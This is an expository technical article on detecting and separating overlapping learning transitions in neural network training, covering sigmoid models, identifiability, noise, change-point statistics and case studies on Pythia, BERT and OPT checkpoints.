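# Telling overlapping transitions apart in neural network training

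## What does it mean to tell two training transitions apart?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model gains many abilities during training, at different and often overlapping times, and researchers try to divide the run into stages. They take measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at chosen steps, and call the sequence of measurements the trajectory.

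The running example is a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained for 50,000 steps in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Up to about step 900, the model learned bigrams (which token tends to follow which). By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. By step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, a group of components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token in the context and predict the token that followed it. The loss fell by 2.33 in the first period, 1.22 in the second and 0.58 in the third.

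A transition is a change in the model confined to a limited stretch of training. A stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries, within which one kind of change dominates. A transition need not start or end at a stage boundary. Hoogland and colleagues divide this run into five stages. They found that the components of the later induction circuit began to work together while the model was still learning phrases, before its outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it. The transition to copying therefore began during the phrase-learning stage.

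### The additive model

Suppose an experimenter takes several measurements on every checkpoint and writes them as a vector y(t), where t is the training step. The model used from here on is

y(t) = y₀ + Σₖ uₖ · σ((x − τₖ)/sₖ) + ε(t), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The symbols mean the following:

- y₀ holds the values of the measurements before any transition has begun.
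- x is the position on the time axis, either t itself or its logarithm.
- τₖ is the centre of transition k, the moment at which it is half complete.
- sₖ is its width. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 times s, or about 4.4 s.
- uₖ is its signature, a vector with one entry per measurement, giving the change in that measurement once the transition is complete.
- ε(t) is noise, meaning everything in the measurements that the sum does not account for.

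We can measure three losses on the small model: the loss on tokens that a table of bigrams predicts well, on the last tokens of common phrases, and on tokens that repeat earlier text. With invented numbers, learning bigrams might have the signature (−3, −1, −1) and learning to copy (0, −0.1, −2). The ordinary loss curve shows only a weighted average of the three losses, which reduces each signature to a single number, so on that curve the two changes differ only in timing and size.

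In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) fitted a sigmoid to the learning curve of each of 611 words in four models. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied individual tokens in their contexts and found that each token's loss mostly drops in one localised event, even though the average over tokens is a smooth curve. They offer the sigmoid as a simple description and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

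The same caution applies to the sum. It assumes that a transition's signature is the same regardless of what else the model has already learned, and that all measurements change in proportion to one another during a transition. It also counts a quantity that rises and later falls back as two transitions with opposite signs. This may accurately describe learning followed by forgetting, or it may be an artefact of the chosen curve.

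### Linear and logarithmic time

The first 900 steps of the small model's run take up less than 2% of a linear time axis but contain about half of the total fall in loss. This pattern is usual, so researchers tend to prefer log t. Hoogland and colleagues computed the slopes of their curves against log t because the curves change less as training goes on. Chang and Bergen recorded learning times on a log₁₀ scale and placed more of their roughly 200 checkpoints early. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used nineteen checkpoints for a whole run, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000.

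How close together two transitions are depends on the choice of axis. A sigmoid in ln t with centre ln t₀ and width s equals 1/(1 + (t₀/t)^(1/s)). It is symmetric on the logarithmic axis but has a long right tail when plotted against steps, where its width is roughly s times t₀. With s = 0.3, a transition at step 1,000 is about 300 steps wide, and one at step 40,000 is about 12,000 steps wide. On the logarithmic axis, transitions at steps 1,000 and 4,000 are 4.6 widths apart, but transitions at steps 40,000 and 43,000, which are also separated by 3,000 steps, are only about a quarter of a width apart.

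Switching the horizontal axis between t and ln t can also move a transition's boundaries. The slope against ln t equals t times the slope against t, so a point where a curve is exactly flat is flat on both axes. But many reported boundaries are points where the curve becomes only *nearly* flat, and those can shift.

### Four separate questions

Telling two training transitions apart involves four questions: whether anything changed, how many transitions there were, when each occurred, and what each consisted of. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that settles one can leave the rest open.

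For example, the loss of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, falls steeply between about training steps 20,000 and 30,000. From the loss alone, one would probably infer a single transition. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also measured how well the model's attention follows the grammatical links between words, and how often the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The attention measure jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The preference for grammatical sentences turned upward afterwards, while the loss was still falling. They interpreted the drop as two successive transitions, one in internal structure and one in behaviour. Both transitions still appeared when they used the overall size of the weights as the time axis instead of training steps, so finding two does not depend on which of these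 axes is used.

The questions also differ in difficulty, even for a single abrupt jump in the mean of a series. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) analyzes this case for independent noise. The power to detect a jump depends on the number of observations multiplied by the square of the jump's size, so a jump half as large needs about four times as much data. Extra data barely improve the estimate of *when* the jump happened, because only observations near the jump help locate it. Estimates of the jump's size tend to be too high, because people only measure the jumps they have detected. In simulations with a jump of half the noise's standard deviation, the average overestimate was 62% with 100 observations and 7.4% with 400.

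### Identifiability in principle and in practice

A quantity is identifiable when the data determine it uniquely. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two senses of this for models in biology. A parameter is structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same noiseless output must have the same value for that parameter. It is practically identifiable if the available data give it a finite confidence interval. More data of the same kind can fix a lack of practical identifiability, but not a lack of structural identifiability.

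Separating two sigmoids in one curve can fail in both ways, under different conditions. If they share exactly the same centre and width, the curve depends only on the sum of their sizes. A total size of 1 could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, and more data on that curve cannot show which. If their centres differ, even slightly, a perfect noiseless record determines both sigmoids, apart from which one is called the first, so almost any pair is separable in principle.

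In practice, two transitions can be told apart only if the gap between them is large enough. If they have equal size and width and their centres are one width apart, a single sigmoid about 5% wider matches their sum everywhere to within 0.2% of the total change. At two widths apart, the best single sigmoid is still within 0.8%. If the noise at each checkpoint is 1% of the total change, which is rather clean, telling the one-width pair from a single sigmoid at three standard errors takes well over 500 checkpoints with independent errors, spread across the transition, so nineteen checkpoints for the whole run are far too few.

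In such a case, the confidence interval for the gap between the two transitions includes zero. If the gap is zero, the total change can be divided between them arbitrarily, so the confidence interval for each transition's size is unbounded. The total change, its approximate centre and its overall width are still well determined, even though the analyst cannot tell whether there was one transition or two.

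Sometimes the second sigmoid is clearly needed. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* fitted one sigmoid per word, but *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) used a double sigmoid because its words' learning curves plateaued partway down, which made a single sigmoid unreliable. The height of the plateau closely matched the score a model would get from the word's frequency alone, without using context. That match is better evidence for two transitions than the improved fit, because extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

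### What counts as noise

The term ε(t) covers at least three things, and they behave quite differently.

One source of noise is fluctuation in the optimiser. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights jitter around their general course, and a checkpoint records them at a single moment. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7% within the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. A late transition that moved this score by 1% would be hard to pick out.

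Another source of error is the finite evaluation set. Experimenters normally evaluate every checkpoint on the same questions or texts, and another equally good set would give somewhat different scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this error doesn't show up in a training curve at all, because the questions never change. On a coding test of 164 problems, the score of a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, yet the model's curve could look perfectly smooth. Part of the error cancels when one compares two checkpoints on the same problems. The rest remains in the signature, so the measured uₖ describes a transition's effect on these particular problems, and only approximately its effect on the ability they are meant to measure.

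The third is variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. Another seed gives another model with its own centres, widths and signatures, so strictly this is not measurement error. The broad order of learning seems robust. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a consistent pattern over training in how far word frequency and short-phrase statistics account for models' predictions. The details are less stable. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverged between steps 256 and 2,000, while the loss kept falling in all of them. Hoogland and colleagues found that the early stages in the small language model recurred in all five seeds they tried, but the last stage split further in three of them.

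Averaging over seeds can blur transitions together. If the centre of a transition varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2s, the averaged curve looks like one transition about 50% wider, and neighbouring transitions that were distinct in every run may merge. If several runs are available, it is safer to fit each one separately and compare the results. *PolyPythias* (2025) supplies ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It extends *Pythia* (2023), which has one run per model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing.

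Most theorems about detecting and locating changes assume that errors at successive observations are independent, but errors along a training run are correlated. Reusing the same evaluation set is enough to correlate them, and the optimiser's updates also depend on earlier ones. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) studies late training near a minimum of the loss. When each example appears exactly once per pass through the data, the errors in the batch gradients must sum to zero over the pass, so an error in one direction makes later errors in the opposite direction more likely. The resulting weight movements stay correlated only briefly in directions where the loss curves steeply, but for up to about one full pass where it is nearly flat.

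Positive correlation between checkpoints is the dangerous kind because it produces slow drifts that look much like transitions. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that if neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the threshold for declaring a change should be multiplied by √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.8 that factor is 3, and nine checkpoints carry about as much information as one independent checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often therefore helps only up to a point. Noise is commonly estimated from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, which makes false detections more likely, because correlated neighbours differ little and the estimate comes out too small.

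### Stages that come from the method

A procedure for finding stages will usually return an answer even when there is too little evidence to determine how many transitions occurred. Chen and colleagues locate a break at the step where the slope over the next Δ steps exceeds the slope over the previous Δ steps by the largest amount. Every curve has such a step, including a smooth one with no transition, and its location can depend on Δ. Hoogland and colleagues identify the stages of the small language model from plateaus in an estimate of the model's complexity. They list four choices that can affect the stage boundaries: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of t or log t, and how flat a curve must be to count as a plateau. They also reuse the same random numbers for the estimate at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother but leaves an error that neighbouring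 points share. Fixing these choices makes the procedure repeatable, but the resulting stages may still reflect the choices rather than a property of the model.

A boundary can also be real but have little to do with what the model is learning. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the step size gradually increases, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this may create artefacts in the same period when their models change fastest.

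These mistakes matter most to people who act on the timing of a transition. In the BERT experiments, Chen and colleagues suppressed attention to grammatical links early in training, then lifted the suppression at different steps. The models performed worst when they lifted it in the middle of a transition.

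## How close together can changes be before change-point methods miss them?

Change-point methods split a series of measurements into segments wherever its behaviour shifts. The simplest version assumes that the measurement stays constant between abrupt jumps, with independent noise added at every checkpoint. This piecewise-constant model is the additive model with all widths set to zero. Statisticians have worked out how small and how close together abrupt jumps can be before every method fails. Those limits are a useful starting point for real transitions, which take time, because gradual changes and correlated errors generally make the task harder.

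### Finding the jumps

Suppose an analyst suspects a jump at a particular point, with a checkpoints before it and b checkpoints after it. The obvious test compares the two averages. If there is no jump, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(1/a + 1/b) times that of the noise, so the analyst divides by this quantity:

C = (mean after − mean before) / (v · √(1/a + 1/b)),

where v is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the CUSUM statistic, short for cumulative sum. Without a jump, C follows a standard normal distribution and rarely goes beyond ±3. To look for a jump at an unknown position, the analyst computes C at every position and takes the largest absolute value.

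Penalised least squares handles several jumps at once. The cost of a segment is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's average, and each jump adds a fixed penalty λ. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a jump between every two checkpoints. A run with 154 checkpoints has about 10⁴⁶ possible segmentations, far too many to try, but dynamic programming finds the best one by building it up from the left. Let F(v) be the lowest penalised cost for the first v checkpoints, starting from F(0) = −λ. Then

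F(v) = min over u < v of [F(u) + cost(u + 1, …, v) + λ].

Here u is the last checkpoint before the final segment. The recursion works because the best way to segment the first u checkpoints doesn't depend on what comes later. For 154 checkpoints, the recursion takes about 12,000 comparisons.

PELT, a faster version introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), drops a candidate u for the last jump once F(u) + cost(u + 1, …, v) is at least F(v) for some later v. Splitting a segment never increases its squared error, so for any checkpoint after v, a last jump at v does at least as well as one at u. PELT therefore returns the same answer as the full search. According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), its running time can still grow with the square of the series length, and becomes linear mainly when the number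 of changes grows with the length. With a few hundred checkpoints, either version is fast. The choice of λ matters much more, and Yu (2020), in *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation*, calls selecting such tuning parameters an open topic.

Binary segmentation is a shortcut that computes C over the whole series, cuts at the largest value if it exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process on each piece. It can miss a rise followed by a fall. Suppose a measurement rises by two noise standard deviations for the middle 20 of 154 checkpoints, then drops back. A cut at either change groups the 20 raised checkpoints with 67 ordinary ones, so the expected C is 2.8. With a threshold of 3.2, the procedure will often report no changes. Comparing the raised checkpoints with just the 67 before them would give an expected C of 7.9.

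Multiscale methods fix this by computing C over many stretches of different lengths. Wild binary segmentation draws the stretches at random, while moving-sum methods compare two adjacent windows of equal length. *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, 2018) proves that both wild binary segmentation and penalised least squares come close to the best possible accuracy. The paper also corrects errors in the original proof for wild binary segmentation.

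### The energy of a change point

Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, measure how detectable a jump is by its energy:

E = d · √(ab/(a + b)).

Here d is the size of the jump in noise standard deviations, and a and b are the numbers of checkpoints on each side between the jump and the nearest other change or the end of the series. The fraction ab/(a + b) acts as an effective segment length, which is half the length of either side when the two are equal and close to the length of the shorter side when they are very unequal. The energy is also the expected size of C when the analyst compares exactly those two segments, so it measures how far the jump raises the statistic above the noise.

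If a series of n checkpoints contains at most one jump, the smallest energy that guarantees detection wherever the jump lies is about √(2 log log n), using natural logarithms. If there may be several jumps and the segments are short, the threshold rises to about √(2 log n). This is because a short segment could lie in many places, and noise could look like one in any of them. For a single jump, only the order of magnitude of its distance from the ends matters, so there are far fewer chances for noise to look like a jump.

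These limits apply to all possible methods. Yu considers any rule that turns a series into a list of estimated changes, and looks for the case where it does worst among all series with a given length, jump size and spacing. When the jumps are too small or too close together, the theorem implies that every rule's worst-case expected error is at least half the smallest gap between changes, however long the series is.

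A method may still succeed on some series below the threshold. An analyst who knows roughly where to look, perhaps from another run, can also detect changes below it. The lower bounds assume independent Gaussian errors, abrupt jumps and a single measured series. Measuring many outputs at once can lower the threshold, because their errors partly average out.

### An example with 154 checkpoints

Each run in the Pythia family of language models has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at doubling steps from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. For n = 154, √(2 log n) is 3.17. If the segments on both sides of a jump each have length L, the energy is d√(L/2), so L must be at least 2 × 3.17²/d². A jump of one noise standard deviation needs about 20 checkpoints on each side, and a jump of two needs about 5.

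The exact constants vary between papers. Verzelen and colleagues have a sharper threshold that falls as the segments get longer. For equal segments, its main term replaces log n with log(2n/L), but they also add terms that depend on how certain the detection must be. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo prove that consistent location is impossible when the gap is below about log n/d², but their guarantee of success contains an unspecified constant. When a jump's energy is exactly at a threshold, noise is as likely to push C below it as above it. To detect the jump nine times out of ten, the energy must be about 1.3 higher.

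| Criterion, for n = 154 | Checkpoints per side, jump of 1 | Checkpoints per side, jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven impossible below this gap (for large n) | 5 | 1 |
| Main term of the sharper threshold | 13 | 5 |
| Energy equal to √(2 log n) | 20 | 5 |
| Nine detections in ten, with √(2 log n) as the threshold | 40 | 10 |

Even a threshold of 3.17 isn't strict. In 154 independent comparisons of pure noise, at least one would exceed it about a fifth of the time.

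The single-jump formula gives a threshold of 1.80, which is too low for a series this short because the constants that the theory leaves out are larger than the log log term. Even an analyst who knows exactly where the jump would be needs an energy of 2.8 to catch it 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate.

The spacing these methods need between changes is measured in checkpoints, so the minimum number of training steps between them depends on how often checkpoints were saved. In the later part of a Pythia run, two jumps of one noise standard deviation need to be about 20 checkpoints (20,000 steps) apart, and two jumps of twice that size about 5 checkpoints (5,000 steps) apart. Before step 1,000 there are only eleven checkpoints, so a jump there can't have 20 on each side. Five checkpoints in that period cover a 32-fold increase in the number of steps.

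Once a jump is large enough to detect, the error in its location is of order 1/d² checkpoints, where d is the jump's size in noise standard deviations, regardless of the length of the series. A jump of one standard deviation can be off by a checkpoint or a few, and a jump half that size by about four times as much. Verzelen and colleagues also show that many changes too small to detect don't make the large ones much harder to find. This matters for training, where many small changes may occur in the background.

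*The Ignition Index* (2026) shows how sparse checkpoints limit the precision of change-point estimates. It applies PELT to 19 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with at least three checkpoints per segment. It measures an index computed by fitting sigmoids to how well simple classifiers can read information from successive layers. PELT places a change at step 256, where the average index rises from about 40 to 66. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 128 and 512, so an uncertainty of one checkpoint either way spans a fourfold range of steps.

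### Gradual changes and correlated errors

A piecewise-constant method can only describe a gradual rise as a series of jumps. Suppose a measurement climbs in a straight line by ten noise standard deviations over 40 of the 154 checkpoints, and is flat before and after. Fitting it with K jumps leaves a squared error of about 333/K², in units of the noise variance. The common penalty of 2 log n adds about 10 per jump. The sum of error and penalty is lowest at K = 4, so the method reports four changes for a single rise.

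More data makes this worse. With eight times as many checkpoints over the same period, the best staircase has seven jumps. The extra jumps reduce the error by more than the penalty for adding them, but they don't correspond to separate transitions.

One remedy is to fit straight lines instead of constant levels. The straight ramp then has just two change points, at its start and end. Yu gives a limit for this case too: if the slope changes by g noise standard deviations per checkpoint, then g × gap^(3/2) must exceed a quantity of order √(log n). Halving the change in slope therefore requires a gap about 1.6 times as long. The location error is of order g^(−2/3) checkpoints, or about 2.5 for this ramp, up to a constant. But a sigmoid has no corners, so with precise enough data a straight-line fit will also split one transition into extra pieces.

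Correlated errors produce false change-points even when the series has no trend. With independent errors, C at the midpoint of 154 checkpoints exceeds 3.17 in only 0.15% of series without a jump. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring errors, it does so in about 27%, or about 62% if the analyst also estimates the noise from differences between neighbouring checkpoints. With the higher threshold that Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend for correlated errors, a jump of one noise standard deviation would need about 180 checkpoints on each side to be detected, more than the whole run contains.

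Detecting changes during training is even harder, because a monitor has only the data so far. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested CUSUM and two related alarms on networks trained without labels, in runs where the learned representation was known to get worse. Even the best combinations of signal and alarm, chosen after the fact, went off within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. They also went off in some runs with no decline. Part of the problem was that the loss kept improving while the representation got worse, so no alarm threshold on the loss could have detected the decline.

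### Breaks in the slope

The breaks that Chen and colleagues located in BERT's training are bends in a curve, not jumps in its level. For a measurement f and a window Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If there is no checkpoint at the required distance, the method interpolates between existing checkpoints. The formula detects an upward bend, so one has to reverse the sign for a falling loss curve. Otherwise, it will return the end of the drop instead of the start.

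On a sigmoid, the break marks the onset of the transition. With a very small window, it falls 1.3 widths before the centre, when the transition is 21% complete. With a window of four widths, it falls about 2.5 widths before the centre. Two abilities with the same centre can therefore have different breaks if one develops more slowly, and the order of the breaks need not match the order of the centres.

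The formula also uses only three values, however many checkpoints there are. If their errors are independent, the result has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4, times the noise. With a window of one width, the bend in a sigmoid is 9% of the total change, so the transition must be more than 80 times the noise for the bend to exceed three standard deviations. A window of four widths lowers this to about 11 times, but is more likely to include a neighbouring transition.

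### Hidden states shared by many runs

The methods so far analyse one run at a time. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead fitted one model to many runs of the same task. They trained 40 networks per task with different seeds and computed 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical values of the statistics, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They chose the number of states with BIC, a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The fitted model maps the states and the paths that runs take between them.

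The map is most informative when runs take different paths. In one task, small networks learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some networks went directly from the initial state to the final one, while others passed through additional states and took thousands of epochs longer to generalise. The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when networks reached 90% accuracy on new examples. Some of this association is automatic, because a slow run spends longer in the states that come before success, and Hu and colleagues make clear that they aren't forecasting.

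They also tested whether changing the training set-up would change the paths. They added layer normalisation, which keeps the scale of a network's internal signals steady, and reduced the batch size. The addition networks then learned about 30 times faster and all followed a single path. When they removed two stabilising features from an image classifier, its single path split into a fast one and a slow one. These experiments are good evidence that the forks reflect something about training and not just the fitting procedure.

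The boundaries along a single path are less convincing. With its usual design, the image classifier trained smoothly, and all 40 runs went through the same states in the same order. The overall size of the weights rose at every boundary. A model whose states have constant averages has to split a steady rise into pieces, just as a least-squares fit with constant segments turns a ramp into steps. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes training is linear, discrete and Markovian.

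*PolyPythias* uses similar maps to look for unstable runs among its 50 training runs. Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model stand out, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. Across its analyses, the paper describes an initial learning phase from steps 1,000 to 10,000 and a critical phase from 10,000 to 100,000. These boundaries are powers of ten, so they are best read as approximate rather than as estimated change points.

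### Distances between output distributions

A change in a language model may leave its loss and test scores almost the same. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the text a model produces at different checkpoints. For each point in training, they average the output distributions of the L checkpoints before it and the L checkpoints after it, then measure the distance between the two averages. Their main measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell which side a text came from. They treat local peaks in the distance as possible transitions. This resembles a moving-sum test that compares whole distributions instead of means.

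They applied the method to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using ten-token continuations. With L = 1 and very short prompts, the distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. When they compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak, the outputs were almost the same, so each peak came from a single outlier checkpoint rather than a boundary between stages. With L = 6, the curve mainly showed rapid change at the start of training and a peak near step 80,000, around when the weights in one layer also changed quickly.

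The longer window suppresses isolated outliers, but it averages over 6,000 steps on each side, so it can merge transitions closer together than that. The method also has no equivalent of the energy threshold. A peak shows that the outputs changed faster at that point than nearby, but the analyst still has to judge whether the change is larger than the usual variation between checkpoints.

### A test on grammar learning

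In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied change-point methods to a small language model as it learned grammar. They trained the 12-layer model OPT-125M on BabyLM, a 100-million-word text collection, and saved checkpoints at irregular intervals up to step 30,800, more often early on. They tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a set of 67 classes of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each checkpoint, they computed the gap in perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is a loss-based measure that is lower when the model assigns a sentence more probability.

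They first sorted the classes by the average gap over the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints. In 34 classes the model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods, and in 24 it favoured the ungrammatical ones in both. In the other nine it started out wrong and ended up right. They suspect that misleading word pairs cause many of the lasting errors. For example, "is about" is far more common than "is irritating", so the model can favour an ungrammatical sentence that contains "is about". They considered 14 of the persistently wrong classes suitable for checking this idea, and judged by hand that 12 of them fit it.

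They then looked for the moment of change in each class, using a version of CUSUM and ruptures, a software package that implements PELT and binary segmentation.

| Pattern | Classes | Average change point, CUSUM | Average change point, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

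Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase of structure formation culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The individual CUSUM results don't support this well, because only 2 of the 67 change points fall in that range. Thirty-three are at steps 350 or 1,250, and 20 are at step 17,000 or later. The averages of 5,542 and 7,351 come mostly from combining very early change points with very late ones.

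Their formula probably explains some of this spread. They take the difference between the averages before and after each checkpoint, without dividing by √(1/a + 1/b). This difference is much noisier near the ends of a series, where one of the averages covers few checkpoints. In a series of 154, its standard deviation after the third checkpoint is 3.6 times that at the middle. Noise therefore tends to put the maximum near an end, even though they excluded a small fraction of checkpoints there. Eighteen of their change points are at step 350, and eight are at steps 28,000 or 30,000. Some of the early ones may be real, but the unweighted formula can't distinguish them from noise.

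The ruptures results have a different problem. All 67 classes share just five change points, at steps 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. This may be because the package by default considers only every fifth point as a possible change. The authors preferred CUSUM because it separated the three patterns more clearly (p = 0.0006). But they had defined the patterns by whether the gap changed sign between the early and late checkpoints, so a later change point in the group that switched partly follows from that definition.

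The attention weights give better evidence of a change in this period, as their sizes began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000. However, the reported results come from a single seed, and the listed warm-up of 32,000 steps is longer than the training analysed. The step size was therefore still rising at the last checkpoint, which could have affected when both the weights and the grammar scores changed.

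## When can one smooth curve be split into separate sigmoids?

Change-point methods represent a gradual rise as a series of abrupt steps. An analyst who expects gradual transitions can instead fit the curve as a sum of sigmoids, each with its own centre, width and size. How well this works depends on how far apart the centres are and how well the analyst knows the shape of a single transition.

### Why learning curves are S-shaped

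The sigmoid is an exact solution for one simple kind of network, the deep linear network, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. A deep linear network just multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in turn. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other.

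The correlations between inputs and correct outputs can be divided into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength q measures how strongly the two go together. Let a(t) be the strength the network has given the mode so far, starting from a small value a₀. Saxe and colleagues assume two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that are balanced between the layers and keep the modes separate. Each mode then follows its own equation:

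da/dt = 2a(q − a), with the solution a(t) = q / (1 + (q/a₀ − 1)e^(−2qt)).

Time is in units of the learning time constant, one divided by the learning rate. The solution is a sigmoid of size q with centre ln(q/a₀ − 1)/(2q) and width 1/(2q), so the network learns stronger modes earlier and faster.

The factor a in the equation comes from the two layers. The gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so small weights grow slowly at first and then speed each other up. The factor q − a stops the growth once the network has learned the mode. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a one-layer model, where each mode starts approaching its final value immediately, without an initial plateau.

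Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights, which don't meet the assumptions exactly. The formula still described their learning curves reasonably well, and also those of a nonlinear network trained on the same task. They warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

The formula describes a mode's strength, but the loss has a different shape. A mode contributes (q − a)²/2 to the squared error, which is proportional to the square of a falling sigmoid. This contribution has halved by 0.88 widths before the mode's centre, and it falls fastest 0.69 widths before the centre. A sigmoid fitted to the loss would therefore put the transition too early, even if the modes are perfectly logistic.

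Many such transitions can add up to a smooth curve. Nam and colleagues describe a solvable model in which each mode is a separate skill and some skills are much more common in the data than others. After they calibrated the model on one skill, its curves closely matched those of a nonlinear two-layer network learning the others.

If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the time needed to learn it grows as k^(1+α). By time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/(1+α)) skills. The frequencies of the remaining skills add up to a power-law loss proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)). The first few skills may produce visible steps, but later steps are closer together on a logarithmic time axis and merge.

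### The decomposition is unique without noise

A sum of sigmoids in time has the same formula as a small neural network with time as its only input and one hidden unit per transition, so a 1992 theorem by Sussmann applies directly. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) states the theorem for networks with one input in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. If two networks compute the same function and neither has a redundant hidden unit, they have the same units, apart from their order and a sign change that leaves the function unchanged.

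For training curves, this extends the earlier result from two sigmoids to any number. A noiseless curve also determines the number of transitions, as long as no two have the same centre and width.

One way to see why is to extend the curve to complex values of time x. The sigmoid σ((x − τ)/s) becomes infinite at x = τ ± iπs, and again at odd multiples of that distance from τ. The nearest of these points give both the centre τ and the width s. If several sigmoids have the same centre, the narrowest has the nearest infinite points, and none of the others shares them. An analyst could identify that sigmoid, subtract it and repeat until nothing was left.

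Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, note that the two functions need to agree only on some open interval, however short. If a training curve were exactly a sum of sigmoids, a perfect record of the first 1% of the run would therefore determine every later transition, but no real record is nearly precise enough for this.

Bioli and colleagues also prove a form of stability. If a sequence of sums of n sigmoids approaches a curve that is itself a sum of n distinct sigmoids, their centres, widths and sizes must approach the true ones. This is reassuring for an analyst who knows how many transitions there are, but the theorem doesn't specify how small the errors must be.

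The guarantee fails when the curve isn't a sum of that many distinct sigmoids. Suppose a measurement rises briefly and then falls back to its old level, following the derivative of a sigmoid. Two sigmoids of sizes 10 and −10 with centres 0.1 widths apart match this bump almost exactly. Sizes of 100 and −100 with centres 0.01 widths apart match it even better, and the fit keeps improving as the sizes grow and the gap shrinks. If a fit returns two huge transitions of opposite sign, it is therefore more likely that the model is wrong than that two real events occurred.

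### When two transitions make two peaks

A common way to look for separate transitions is to plot the rate of change and count the peaks. A single sigmoid's rate of change is a symmetric bump, called the learning pulse. Two pulses may produce two peaks or merge into a single peak.

Take two transitions of equal size and width, and measure time in widths. If their centres are a distance d apart, the combined rate of change is

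r(x) = σ′(x − d/2) + σ′(x + d/2).

By symmetry, r is flat at the midpoint x = 0. Whether the midpoint is a peak or a dip depends on the second derivative there, which is 2σ‴(d/2). For the logistic sigmoid,

σ‴ = σ′(1 − 6σ′), where σ′ = σ(1 − σ).

The midpoint is a dip when σ′(d/2) is below 1/6. This happens when σ(d/2) exceeds (1 + 1/√3)/2, or about 0.79, which gives

d > 2 ln(2 + √3) ≈ 2.63 widths.

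The same argument is well known for normal distributions. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, use it to show that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Among young American adults, the average heights of men and women differ by 5.2 inches, with standard deviations of just under 3 inches. The difference is less than two standard deviations, so the combined distribution has only one peak.

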